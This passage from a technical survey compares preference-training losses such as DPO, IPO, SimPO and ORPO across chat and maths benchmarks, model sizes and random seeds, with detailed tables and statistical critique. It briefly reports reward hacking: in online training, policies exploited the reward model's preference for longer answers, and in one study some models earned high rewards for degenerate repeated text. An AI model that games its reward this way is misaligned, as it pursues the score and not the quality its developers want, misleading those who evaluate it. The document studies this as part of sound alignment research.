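Another option is to choose prompts more carefully. In *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate how large a gradient each pair would produce, using only the current policy's probabilities for its two answers. A large gradient indicates that the policy hasn't yet learned the preference. Their system generates answers for only a small subset of the prompts, whereas earlier selection methods generated answers for every prompt and then discarded most of them. It cut total computation to about a third on models with 1.7 to 8 billion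 parameters, without lowering average performance on 13 tasks.

Fresh samples also give the policy more opportunity to exploit flaws in the model that judges its answers. In Lanchantin and colleagues' chat runs, answers grew longer because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores, so the team chose checkpoints by a length-adjusted reward. Fully online DPO on chat prompts also cut the model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 47.4% to 35.0%.

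## Comparisons on chat benchmarks

Papers that propose a new loss usually report that it beats DPO, but the amount of baseline tuning varies between papers. Several teams have compared existing losses on the same chat model and data. Early comparisons mostly ranked IPO below DPO, but the most thorough comparison found no reliable difference between them.

### Early comparisons on 7-billion-parameter models

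In January 2024, Hugging Face compared DPO, IPO and KTO on two models derived from Mistral 7B: the SFT version of Zephyr and the chat model OpenHermes. It trained each model with each loss at ten values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.9, for 60 runs in all, and scored the results on MT-Bench. With Zephyr, all three losses did best at 0.01, the smallest value tested. DPO had the highest score there, but KTO did better than DPO at most other values. With OpenHermes, the best $\beta$ differed between losses.

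In the first version of these results, IPO came last. Hugging Face then changed its implementation of IPO to average log-ratios over tokens and repeated the runs. The corrected IPO roughly matched DPO, and both beat KTO.

Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Alignment*, added contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) to the comparison, which drops DPO's reference model and adds an SFT term. They trained both the base Mistral 7B and Zephyr's SFT model on UltraFeedback, and GPT-4 graded the models' MT-Bench answers. With SFT, DPO scored 6.75, KTO 6.65, CPO 6.4 and IPO 6.18. Without it, DPO fell to 4.92 and IPO to 3.11, while KTO and CPO scored about the same.

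Saeidi and colleagues call KTO the best method on MT-Bench, although DPO scored 0.1 higher in these results. A gap that small means little. Interconnects' *RLHF progress* notes that the MT-Bench scores of Zephyr's own tuning runs differed by amounts that many people consider noise. IPO's deficit of 0.57 is harder to dismiss. But Saeidi and colleagues kept $\beta$ fixed, as *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* points out, and a value that suits DPO may be far from the best one for IPO.

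All four losses did best with 1,000 to 10,000 of the 63,000 available pairs. Saeidi and colleagues conclude that preference training after SFT doesn't need much data. With fixed settings, the longer runs may instead have moved the policy too far from the reference model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the starting point mattered more than the loss. Scores ranged from 59.1% to 59.9% after SFT and from 62.3% to 63.1% without it.

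### DPO and IPO in the SimPO and Tülu 3 experiments

Meng and colleagues ran a broader comparison for their SimPO paper. They trained four models on preference pairs, two starting from their own SFT models and two from existing instruction-following models. These are their results for DPO and IPO:

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled), DPO | AlpacaEval 2, IPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, IPO |
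|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B after SFT | 15.1% | 11.8% | 10.4% | 7.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 26.8% | 20.3% | 16.3% | 16.2% |
| Llama 3 8B after SFT | 18.2% | 14.4% | 15.9% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.3% | 35.6% | 32.6% | 30.5% |

DPO beat IPO on AlpacaEval 2 in every setting, by 3.3 to 6.5 points. On Arena-Hard, IPO matched DPO with one model and beat it with the Llama 3 SFT model, reversing that model's AlpacaEval 2 ranking. Meng and colleagues tried three values of $\beta$ for DPO and four of $\tau$ for IPO, all at least 0.01, and tuned the learning rate for both.

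The team behind Tülu 3 left IPO out when it chose a loss in 2024, but its trials show how much a single loss can vary. It trained an early SFT checkpoint on UltraFeedback and averaged the scores over a suite of benchmarks:

| Loss | Settings tried | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, no preference training | – | 55.7 | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 | 52.9 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 | 55.2 |
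| PPO | 2 | 54.5 | 55.5 |
| DPO with length normalisation | 6 | 46.8 | 57.3 |

Length-normalised DPO scored highest and became the loss for the released models. Its scores across six settings spanned 10.5 points, more than twice the gap between the best and worst losses when each is judged by its best run. Only two of the six settings improved on the SFT model. If the team had tried length-normalised DPO only once or twice, as it did the other losses, it could easily have come last.

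Learning rates caused similar trouble earlier. According to Lambert, DPO spread only after people had worked out suitable data and settings, especially the surprisingly low learning rates it needs.

### Eight losses with a shared SFT stage

The most careful comparison is *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, which a team at the company T-Tech presented at a machine learning conference in 2026. The team compared eight losses using the same starting model and data. It fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on about 208,000 UltraChat dialogues, then trained each model on about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs. All the experiments, including some on other tasks, took about 651 GPU-days.

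Four of the losses are familiar: DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO. The other four score each answer largely on its own:

- **APO-Zero** (anchored preference optimisation) raises the chosen answer's log-ratio and lowers the rejected answer's, with a push that fades as either moves away from zero.
- **NCA** (noise contrastive alignment) also raises one and lowers the other, but adds a term that stops the chosen answer's log-ratio from growing without limit.
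- **Cal-DPO** (calibrated DPO) adds two squared errors to DPO's loss, giving the chosen answer's log-ratio a target of $1/(2\beta)$ and the rejected answer's a target of $-1/(2\beta)$.
- **ASFT** (aligned supervised fine-tuning) uses ORPO's odds, raising the chosen answer's and lowering the rejected answer's separately.

ASFT and ORPO normally include an SFT term. The team removed this term from both methods and ran them after the shared SFT stage. The team also multiplied their log-odds by a new parameter $\beta$ so that every loss had a comparable setting to tune.

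It tried at least six values of $\beta$ per loss and, in principle, four learning rates. In practice, DPO and IPO got three learning rates on the Llama models, because their results were already getting worse towards the low end. SimPO got only one on the 8B model. The table shows the best result for each loss. The figures in brackets are standard errors for AlpacaEval 2 and the distances to the ends of the confidence interval for Arena-Hard:

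| Loss | 3B, AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | 3B, Arena-Hard | 8B, AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | 8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.0% (0.3) | 1.4% (−0.4, +0.4) | 10.3% (0.5) | 2.6% (−0.5, +0.6) |
| DPO | 11.4% (0.6) | 6.8% (−1.0, +0.9) | 26.8% (0.8) | 19.0% (−1.9, +1.8) |
| IPO | 11.2% (0.6) | 6.8% (−1.0, +1.1) | 28.2% (0.8) | 19.1% (−1.6, +1.5) |
| SimPO | 10.6% (0.4) | 6.4% (−1.0, +1.1) | 27.7% (0.8) | 21.5% (−1.9, +1.9) |
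| ORPO | 10.7% (0.5) | 6.6% (−1.0, +1.1) | 28.3% (0.7) | 20.9% (−2.0, +2.0) |
| APO-Zero | 10.4% (0.5) | 6.0% (−1.0, +0.9) | 23.2% (0.8) | 17.3% (−1.8, +1.8) |
| NCA | 10.3% (0.5) | 5.1% (−0.7, +0.8) | 23.2% (0.8) | 15.1% (−1.5, +1.6) |
| Cal-DPO | 10.6% (0.6) | 4.8% (−0.9, +0.9) | 23.2% (0.8) | 15.2% (−1.5, +1.6) |
| ASFT | 10.6% (0.6) | 5.1% (−0.9, +0.9) | 20.8% (0.8) | 13.5% (−1.6, +1.5) |

On the 3B model, every loss roughly doubled the SFT model's AlpacaEval 2 score, and the differences between losses were mostly within the error. On the 8B model, the eight losses fell into two groups, with DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO scoring higher. IPO beat DPO by 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, only about 1.2 times the combined standard error, and the two were level on Arena-Hard.

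SimPO's lead over DPO also shrank. In Meng and colleagues' experiment with Llama 3 8B after SFT, SimPO scored 22.0% on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO scored 18.2%. In the T-Tech experiment, which used the slightly newer Llama 3.1, the gap was 0.8 points instead of 3.8. Part of SimPO's original lead may have come from insufficient tuning of DPO, since Meng and colleagues tried no $\beta$ below 0.01 for DPO and the T-Tech team's best value was 0.003.

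### How much the tuning matters

The 8B results depend on which settings each loss was allowed to try. This table gives the size of each loss's search, its best settings, and the average AlpacaEval 2 score of its three best runs:

| Loss | Settings in the grid | Best β | Best learning rate | Average of top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18 | 0.003 | 0.000001 | 26.2% |
| IPO | 18 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 27.1% |
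| SimPO | 7 | 1.0 | 0.0000006 | 27.0% |
| ORPO | 24 | 0.5 | 0.0000005 | 25.7% |
| APO-Zero | 28 | 0.003 | 0.0000003 | 22.5% |
| NCA | 36 | 0.0003 | 0.0000003 | 22.5% |
| Cal-DPO | 24 | 0.0003 | 0.0000003 | 22.8% |
| ASFT | 24 | 0.1 | 0.0000007 | 20.3% |

Averaging each loss's top three runs favours losses that work at several settings over those with one lucky run. By this measure, IPO came first and ORPO dropped from first to fourth, because ORPO's second- and third-best runs scored well below its best. The gap between the two groups remained. The weaker group had larger hyperparameter searches, so a lack of tuning probably doesn't explain its lower scores.

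However, DPO and IPO did best at the highest learning rate tested, and APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO at the lowest, so a wider search could have improved any of the five. The team also reported each loss's best AlpacaEval 2 run from its search, which inflates those scores somewhat, particularly for losses with more runs. The Arena-Hard scores provide a partial check.

Tuning the new parameter $\beta$ raised AlpacaEval 2 scores on the 8B model by 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT. At the original setting, equivalent to $\beta=1$, ORPO would have scored about 25% and ranked below DPO instead of above it.

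Settings don't transfer reliably between models either. DPO and IPO both did best with a learning rate of 1e-6 on Llama 3.1 8B, but 3e-7 on Mistral 7B. A comparison that reuses one model's settings on another can therefore produce a ranking that reflects the settings rather than the methods. Losses with a reference model were less sensitive to poor settings, although their best scores were no higher.

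### IPO won with almost no restraint

The best value of IPO's $\tau$, which the T-Tech team writes as $\beta$, was 0.001 in all three chat set-ups. The team summed log-ratios over whole answers, so the target margin was $1/(2\times0.001)=500$. With the common default of 0.1, the target would be 5.

A target of 500 rarely pulls a margin back, and on the way there IPO behaves much like a weakly regularised DPO. The next table takes the best setting of each loss on the 8B model and shows how much of its initial push remains as the margin grows:

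| Margin $h$ | DPO, β = 0.003 | IPO, τ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 93% | 90% |
| 100 | 85% | 80% |
| 200 | 71% | 60% |
| 500 | 36% | 0% |

The Adam optimiser rescales each update, so the absolute size of the gradient has little effect, and both losses did best at the same learning rate. DPO and IPO were therefore training the 8B model in nearly the same way up to a margin of about 200. Their similar scores match what the Taylor expansion in *Generalized Preference Optimization* would predict for small scaled margins.

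The search also included tighter targets of 5, 10, 50 and 100, and none did as well on AlpacaEval 2. This is evidence against using IPO with strong regularisation for this kind of training, but not against the theory behind IPO, because each run made only one pass through the pairs and individual margins had little opportunity to become extreme. IPO's target might be more useful in longer training on fewer pairs, which the experiment didn't cover.

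### Comparing two answers or scoring each alone

The T-Tech team sorts the eight losses by how they score an answer and how they use the scores. The score can be the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, or the log-odds of the policy's probability. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the chosen and rejected answers' scores. A pointwise loss raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected one's separately.

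On the 8B model, the pairwise losses averaged 27.7% on AlpacaEval 2 and the pointwise losses averaged 22.6%. Among the pairwise losses, using a reference model in the score made much less difference. DPO and IPO, which use one, averaged 27.5%, while SimPO and ORPO, which don't, averaged 28.0%.

ORPO and ASFT give the cleanest comparison of pairwise and pointwise losses, because they use the same odds and differ only in whether the loss compares the two answers. ORPO beat ASFT by 7.4 points on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. The choice between odds and log-ratios may matter more among pointwise losses, since ASFT came 2.4 points below the average of the three pointwise losses that use log-ratios.

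To test whether the split could be due to chance, the team considered all 70 ways of dividing the eight losses into two groups of four. On the 8B model, the pairwise-pointwise split gave the largest gap on every benchmark, for a p-value of $1/70$, or 0.014. On the 3B model, it again gave the largest gap on Arena-Hard, but the gap was only half a point on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 ($p=0.057$) and almost zero on MT-Bench.

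The p-values make the case look somewhat stronger than it is. Shuffling the labels treats eight related losses as interchangeable, and DPO, SimPO and ORPO all use the same logistic function. Cal-DPO is also a hybrid, as it keeps DPO's pairwise term. The comparison excluded KTO, the best-known loss for single answers.

### Prompt-specific bias as an explanation

The T-Tech team attributes the gap to differences between prompts. A policy may give high scores to both answers to one prompt and low scores to both answers to another. This shift doesn't indicate which answer is better. It has no effect on pairwise losses, but part of the training with a pointwise loss goes toward removing it.

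Suppose the scaled scores of the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt are 3 and 2. Subtracting 2.5 from both gives 0.5 and −0.5 and leaves the ranking and the gap unchanged:

| Scores (chosen, rejected) | Pairwise loss, $-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)$ | Pointwise loss, $-\log\sigma(r_w)-\log\sigma(-r_l)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2 | 0.31 | 2.18 |
| 0.5, −0.5 | 0.31 | 0.95 |

The pointwise loss falls by more than half even though the policy has learned nothing about which answer is better. The team proves more generally that adding the same small amount to every score for a prompt normally changes a pointwise loss but doesn't change a pairwise loss. In a pairwise loss, the amounts added to the chosen and rejected scores cancel, just as $Z(x)$ does in DPO.

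The team then reproduced the effect in an artificial problem where prompts and answers were single numbers. For half the prompts, the team added a bias of 0.9 to the quality of both answers. It trained very small neural networks to rank the answers and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. Pairwise and pointwise losses did equally well without the bias. When the bias was added, their results overlapped for networks with one hidden unit, but pairwise losses did better with three. The difference disappeared with more than four units, when the network could remove the bias and still rank the answers.

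By this account, pairwise losses have an advantage only when the task is moderately hard for the model. The T-Tech team compares the 3B model on chat data to the network with one hidden unit, and the 8B model to the one with three. Its example of an easy task is summarising Reddit posts, where models trained with seven of the eight losses beat the reference summaries in 90% to 93% of comparisons. But because a task can be too easy, moderately hard or too hard, the explanation is consistent with a gap that either grows or shrinks with model size, unless someone measures in advance how hard the task is for a given model.

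Measurements on the trained language models partly support the explanation. The team used a statistic that is close to 1 when most of the variation in scores lies between prompts and −1 when it all lies within them. If a second prompt's answers in the example above scored −1 and −2, the statistic would be 0.88 before removing the shifts and −1 afterwards. On the 8B chat model, the statistic was higher for the pairwise losses, as the explanation predicts. On the 3B model, results were mixed for both chat and summaries.

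The size of the effect is also in doubt at the settings that worked best. If $\beta=0.0003$ and both answers' log-ratios have fallen to −100, NCA raises the chosen answer's log-ratio with a strength of $0.261\beta$ and lowers the rejected answer's with a strength of $0.246\beta$. The difference, which raises both log-ratios together, is only about 6% of either strength. Removing prompt-specific bias would account for much of the training only if the log-ratios were far larger or this small imbalance mattered more than it appears to. The cause of the difference in benchmark scores is therefore less well established than the difference itself.

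### Separate SFT, and how much of it

The shared SFT stage helped ORPO and ASFT considerably. To check this without adding data, the T-Tech team trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback alone, using the chosen answers for SFT and the pairs for preference training:

| Training | ORPO, AlpacaEval 2 | ORPO, Arena-Hard | ASFT, AlpacaEval 2 | ASFT, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage from the base model | 14.8% | 8.4% | 14.5% | 7.5% |
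| SFT, then the original loss | 13.4% | 7.7% | 11.4% | 7.5% |
| SFT, then the loss without its SFT term | 24.1% | 15.3% | 16.4% | 10.6% |

SFT alone scored 6.7% on AlpacaEval 2, and SFT followed by DPO scored 23.4%. Doing SFT first improved ORPO only when the team also removed the SFT term from the second stage. The team considers that term redundant because ORPO's preference term already rewards a higher probability for the chosen answer. The single-stage runs had adequate tuning, as the team tried three learning rates, four weights for the preference term, and one or two passes through the data.

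Preference optimisation could work well with little SFT data. The team trained seven SFT models on 1% to 100% of UltraChat, then applied every preference loss to each one and to the base model. Going from 3% to 5% of the dialogues more than doubled the final AlpacaEval 2 score. Most losses reached at least 95% of their full-data score with 5% to 10% of the dialogues, or roughly 10,000 to 21,000. No loss reached its full-data score when starting from the base model.

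These runs reused the settings that worked best after SFT on all of UltraChat. Retuning could only have helped the models trained on less SFT data, so the estimate of how much SFT data is enough is probably too high.

### ORPO's collapse on a Llama model

Another comparison from 2026 shows how badly a method can do in one set-up after winning in another. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, trained three small models that had already gone through instruction tuning. They used UltraFeedback and LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights and freezes the original ones. GPT-5.4-mini graded the answers on MT-Bench:

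| Method | SmolLM3 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.84 | 6.33 | 7.35 |
| DPO | 4.70 | 6.45 | 7.39 |
| SimPO | 4.59 | 6.62 | 7.33 |
| KTO | 4.70 | 6.31 | 7.28 |
| ORPO | 4.70 | 2.12 | 5.41 |
| PPO | 4.94 | 6.23 | 7.37 |
| GRPO | 4.69 | 6.36 | 7.35 |

ORPO lowered Llama's average score from 6.33 to 2.12, with no subject above 3.10. It also lowered Qwen's average by almost two points, but on SmolLM it did as well as DPO and KTO. The other methods barely changed the average of any of the three models. The comparison didn't include IPO, and each average covers only 80 graded turns, so differences of a few tenths are weak evidence.

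ORPO tied for first place on Llama 3.1 8B in the T-Tech comparison, so the collapse can't be a general property of its preference term. The two experiments differ in several ways that could matter. The T-Tech team removed the SFT term, added $\beta$, tuned $\beta$ and the learning rate, and updated all the weights. Sinha and colleagues started from models that already followed instructions, whereas ORPO's designers intended it for base models.

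Sinha and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the models' internal activations to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. KTO made the two easiest to separate, while DPO and ORPO made them harder to separate on Llama and Qwen. Easier separation did not come with higher MT-Bench scores. KTO scored slightly below the starting model in all three cases, while DPO scored slightly above it on Llama and Qwen.

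### Language-model judges and long answers

Chat scores depend on which language model acts as the judge. The T-Tech team ran MT-Bench with Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, as the judge. On Llama 3.1 8B, the SFT model scored 4.14, DPO 5.31 and IPO 5.22. Saeidi and colleagues' DPO score of 6.75 can't be compared with the T-Tech team's 5.31, because they used GPT-4 as the judge and tested a different model.

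GPT-4 models both labelled UltraFeedback and judge AlpacaEval 2, so a loss in the T-Tech comparison could score higher by matching those models' preferences more closely. The MT-Bench results address this concern by using a different judge, Kimi K2.5, which ranked the losses similarly on the 8B model. The four pairwise losses scored between 5.22 and 5.52, and the four pointwise losses between 4.96 and 5.16. However, MT-Bench separates the two groups much less clearly than AlpacaEval 2 does, because IPO, the lowest-scoring pairwise loss, was only 0.06 ahead of APO-Zero, the highest-scoring pointwise loss.

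Length accounts for part of the gaps between losses. These are the 8B model's AlpacaEval 2 win rates with and without the correction for length:

| Loss | Uncorrected | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 23.7% | 26.8% |
| IPO | 24.4% | 28.2% |
| SimPO | 25.6% | 27.7% |
| ORPO | 28.6% | 28.3% |
| APO-Zero | 19.0% | 23.2% |
| NCA | 18.7% | 23.2% |
| Cal-DPO | 18.9% | 23.2% |
| ASFT | 16.3% | 20.8% |

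The length correction raised every win rate except ORPO's, which suggests that ORPO's answers were longer than the others'. ORPO led DPO by 4.9 points before the correction and 1.4 after it. The average gap between pairwise and pointwise losses fell from 7.4 points to 5.1, so length explains perhaps 30% of that gap.

These Arena-Hard scores are not corrected for answer length. SimPO and ORPO, the two losses with the highest uncorrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, also scored highest on Arena-Hard, and longer answers may have helped them there too. AlpacaEval 2's length correction doesn't adjust for other features a judge may favour, such as headings, lists or a confident tone. Interconnects observes that training with DPO on UltraFeedback keeps raising scores on benchmarks like AlpacaEval, which depend heavily on the general impression an answer makes.

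## Comparisons across model sizes, tasks and random seeds

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compares preference losses at four model sizes and over repeated runs. It uses school mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check, whereas chat benchmarks need a judge. The study took about 240 training runs and roughly $700 of computing time. Repeats are useful because two runs of the same method can give different results if, for example, the training examples arrive in a different order. A random seed, the number that starts a program's random number generator, normally controls that order.

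### One model family at four sizes

Li started from the Qwen 2.5 Instruct models, which Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. The problems came from GSM8K, which has 7,473 for training and 1,319 for testing. The preference pairs consisted of the models' own attempts at the training problems, while SFT used the reference solutions. Every method in the table had a learning rate of 0.000001, and all four preference losses had $\beta=0.1$, which gives IPO a target margin of 5. The figures are the percentage of test problems solved:

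| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |

IPO led DPO by 3.2 points at 1.5B and trailed it by 2.5 at 7B. SimPO came last at the three smaller sizes and first at 7B. SFT fell from first at 1.5B to last at 7B, where it improved on the untrained model by only 0.6 points. Part of SFT's decline probably comes from its data. GSM8K's reference solutions are short, and a 7B model that already solves three quarters of the problems may have little to learn from imitating them.

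Model size made by far the largest difference. Before any of this training, the 7B model scored 56 points higher on the test than the 0.5B model. At 1.5B, a version of GRPO reached 58.0%, ahead of every method in the table, but took about six times as long to train as SFT. Li didn't run it at 3B or 7B.

### How answer format changes the 7B ranking

These scores count an answer only if it appears in a set format. Li also reports a flexible score, which accepts other formats. For the 7B models:

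| Training | Set format | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| DPO | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| SimPO | 85.8% | 81.0% |

With flexible scoring, SimPO drops from first to fourth, less than a point above SFT. DPO stays ahead of IPO, by 1.9 points. Li takes SimPO's higher score under strict scoring as a sign that its answers are exceptionally well formatted. The answers may instead continue past the solution and mention other numbers, which would lower only their flexible score. The evaluation software's strict score uses the number after a fixed marker, while its flexible score uses the last number in the text.

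Format also explains why accuracy seems to collapse at 3B. The untrained 3B model solved 62.9% of the problems under flexible scoring and 10.7% under the set format. After training, the flexible scores were 44.3% for SFT, 42.9% for DPO and 40.6% for SimPO, so all three methods made the model worse at finding the answer. The 3B column in the first table is therefore a poor measure of mathematical ability.

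Li also trained the 7B model with LoRA, but updated all the weights at the smaller sizes. To see whether LoRA caused the change in ranking, Li trained the 3B model both ways. SFT scored 18.4% with full training and 18.0% with LoRA, DPO 14.4% and 16.0%, and SimPO 6.9% both times. Li concludes that size caused the reversal. However, the 3B scores mostly reflect formatting, and Li had no full-training run at 7B. The 7B runs also took about five and a half hours each, compared with 12 or 13 minutes for LoRA at 3B. A model a little over twice as large shouldn't need 25 times as long, so the 7B runs may have seen more training examples.

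SimPO's settings were unusual at every model size. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.5$, the required gap in average log-probability is $\gamma/\beta=5$ per token, whereas Meng and colleagues used gaps of 0.56 and 0.3 in two of their own set-ups. To reach a gap of 5, the chosen answer's tokens would have to be about 150 times as probable, on average, as the rejected answer's, which is hardly possible. SimPO therefore kept pushing the two answers apart with almost constant strength throughout training, with no reference model to restrain it. The poor results on small models may reflect these settings rather than SimPO itself.

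### Twenty losses, five runs each

In a separate experiment, Li trained the 1.5B model with 20 losses, using five seeds for each, and compared DPO with each of the other 19 using Welch's t-test. This test divides the difference between two losses' average scores by its standard error, which is estimated from how much each loss's five scores vary. The resulting p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two losses were equally good.

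Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. That threshold is too lenient for 19 comparisons, because if all 20 losses were equally good and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be $1-0.95^{19}$, or 62%. Li therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, and required a p-value below $0.05/19\approx0.0026$.

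Here are six of the 20 losses. The 95% intervals in the last column follow from Li's averages and standard deviations, without the Bonferroni correction:

| Loss | Average | Standard deviation | Lead over DPO | p-value | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| IPO | 52.4% | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 | −0.2 to 5.4 |
| KTO | 50.5% | 2.1 | +0.7 | 0.62 | −2.5 to 3.9 |
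| Hinge | 49.9% | 2.4 | +0.1 | 0.94 | −3.3 to 3.5 |
| DPO | 49.8% | 2.3 | – | – | – |
| SimPO | 38.2% | 2.1 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 | −14.7 to −8.3 |

SimPO was the only loss that differed significantly from DPO at the corrected threshold, and it was worse. Li concludes that practitioners can safely use plain DPO.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "equal"

ORPO's lead of 4.1 points would have been significant on its own, but it is not significant at the corrected threshold. With the correction, the interval widens to roughly −2 to +10 points, which is consistent with either no difference or a lead large enough to matter in practice.

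Showing that two losses are practically equal requires choosing a difference too small to matter, such as one point, and finding that the interval for the measured difference lies entirely within one such margin either side of zero. None of the losses in the table comes close to meeting this standard. Even the hinge loss, whose average almost matches DPO's, could plausibly be three points better or worse.

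Li states that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one point, but that doesn't fit DPO's standard deviation of 2.3. With that much variation, a loss function would need a true lead of about 8 points to pass the corrected threshold 80% of the time. More runs would help considerably. With ten seeds and the same averages and standard deviations, ORPO's p-value would have been about 0.0002.

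The SFT term in ORPO's loss may account for most of its lead. SFT alone scored 54.4% at this size, slightly more than ORPO. This explanation would also fit the experiments of Meng and colleagues, in which ORPO preserved GSM8K scores.

These tests all measure variation between training runs on one fixed set of problems. A different set of 1,319 problems would add sampling error of about 2.7 points either way on a single score near 50%. Most losses also ran at their published defaults. Tuning changed the ranking of losses on chat benchmarks and could do so here.

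### Seeds that changed nothing

Partway through the study, Li found that changing the seed had no effect on most runs. The training program never passed its seed to the PyTorch component that orders the examples, so that component always used seed 0. Repeated runs of SFT and the preference losses processed the same examples in the same order and ended with the same model. DPO at 1.5B, for example, scored 51.18% with each of three seeds.

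Li fixed the fault and repeated some of the runs:

| Model size | Runs after the fix |
|---|---|
| 0.5B | None |
| 1.5B | Three seeds each for SFT, DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO |
| 3B | Two seeds for DPO and one each for SFT, KTO and SimPO |
| 7B | None |

At 1.5B parameters, DPO's average fell to 49.1% and SimPO's fell from 43.4% to 38.7%, while IPO's barely changed. IPO's worst run (52.0%) beat DPO's best (49.6%), so its lead at this size is fairly well supported for these settings. IPO's scores also varied less than DPO's, here and in the 20-loss experiment. IPO's finite target might steady training, although ORPO's scores varied just as little without one.

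DPO's lead over IPO at 7B comes from effectively one run of each. The lead is 33 problems out of 1,319, or 2.5 percentage points. Sampling error alone is nearly three points either way, or somewhat less if both models tend to solve the same problems. The reversal between the two losses could be real, but a single unlucky run could also have produced it.

The fault also affects Li's estimate that the choice of loss makes a difference of only about one point. Li cites a spread of 1.2 points among DPO, IPO and KTO at 1.5B, which matches the scores from before the fix. After the fix, the spread was 3.2 points. In the 20-loss experiment, the averages ranged from 45.8% to 53.9% even without the two worst losses.

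In that experiment, training with 12 of the 20 loss functions ended at the same loss value on all five seeds, as it would if the fault were still present. Yet the models' accuracies varied between seeds. The evaluation always chose the most probable next token, so identical models should have given identical answers. It is unclear what caused the variation, so the p-values are less reliable than their precision suggests.

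### Benchmarks the training did not target

Li also tested the 1.5B models on MATH, a set of 5,000 harder problems. SFT, DPO, KTO, SimPO and the GRPO variant all scored between 26.5% and 27.0%, although their GSM8K scores ranged from 38.7% to 58.0%. The differences on MATH are smaller than the sampling error, so they don't show which method is best on that test.

On three benchmarks of general reasoning, the trained 1.5B models averaged 59.0% to 59.5%, and the untrained one 59.3%. Training on GSM8K barely changed these scores with any method, which left almost no room for differences between the losses. Li takes this as evidence that the choice of method is irrelevant outside the training task, but a narrower reading is safer because training on varied chat data might produce larger differences.

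### Summaries and dialogue over 3,500 runs

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, used many more runs but only one model size. The Google team compared 17 algorithms on Gemma models with 2 billion parameters, in over 3,500 runs. For each algorithm and task, they tried three learning rates, three weights for the KL penalty and three values of a setting specific to the algorithm. They then compared the best models with the SFT model on 200 prompts. These are some of the win rates, with a 2-billion-parameter reward model as the judge:

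| Method | Reddit summaries | Helpfulness and harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | 66% | 48% |
| GRPO | 65% | 63% |
| DPO, online | 62% | 67% |
| PPO | 54% | 57% |
| KTO | 52% | 56% |
| SLiC | 48% | 49% |

Spangher and colleagues list IPO among the consistently best algorithms. This fits its results on summaries, where it tied for first place, but not on dialogue, where it did no better than the SFT model and came 13th of the 18 methods in the full results. Results were similar with a larger, 7-billion-parameter reward model. IPO scored 69% on summaries and 51% on dialogue, while DPO scored 69% on both.

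With 200 prompts, sampling error could easily account for IPO's four-point lead over DPO on summaries, but not for DPO's 19-point lead on dialogue. However, the team ran DPO online and doesn't say it did the same for IPO. If IPO trained on fixed pairs, DPO's lead on dialogue could be due to fresh data just as easily as to its loss. The judge was also only about 70% accurate, and some models received high rewards for degenerate text, including one that repeated a fragment of a word until it reached the length limit.

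The team tried values of 0, 0.5 and 1 for IPO's regularisation setting, and 0 worked best on dialogue. In the original loss, setting this parameter ($\tau$) to 0 would make the target infinite, so the implementation must use it differently. This makes the result hard to compare with other tests of IPO.

Most algorithms performed best at the lowest learning rate tested. Spangher and colleagues suggest that a low learning rate and a strong KL penalty have much the same effect, and that using both can restrict a model too much.

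### Safety on unfamiliar prompts

A single accuracy or win rate can hide large differences in behaviour. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO, KTO, ORPO and PPO, but not IPO, on the 2023 model LLaMA-7B. All four methods started from the same SFT model, which had seen no safety data, and used the same mix of general instructions and safety examples. The paper also tested best-of-16 sampling, in which a reward model picks the best of 16 answers from the SFT model.

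The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered when it should have refused. The familiar prompts come from the same dataset as the safety training, and the other two sets are new to the models:

| Method | Familiar prompts | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| Best of 16 | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
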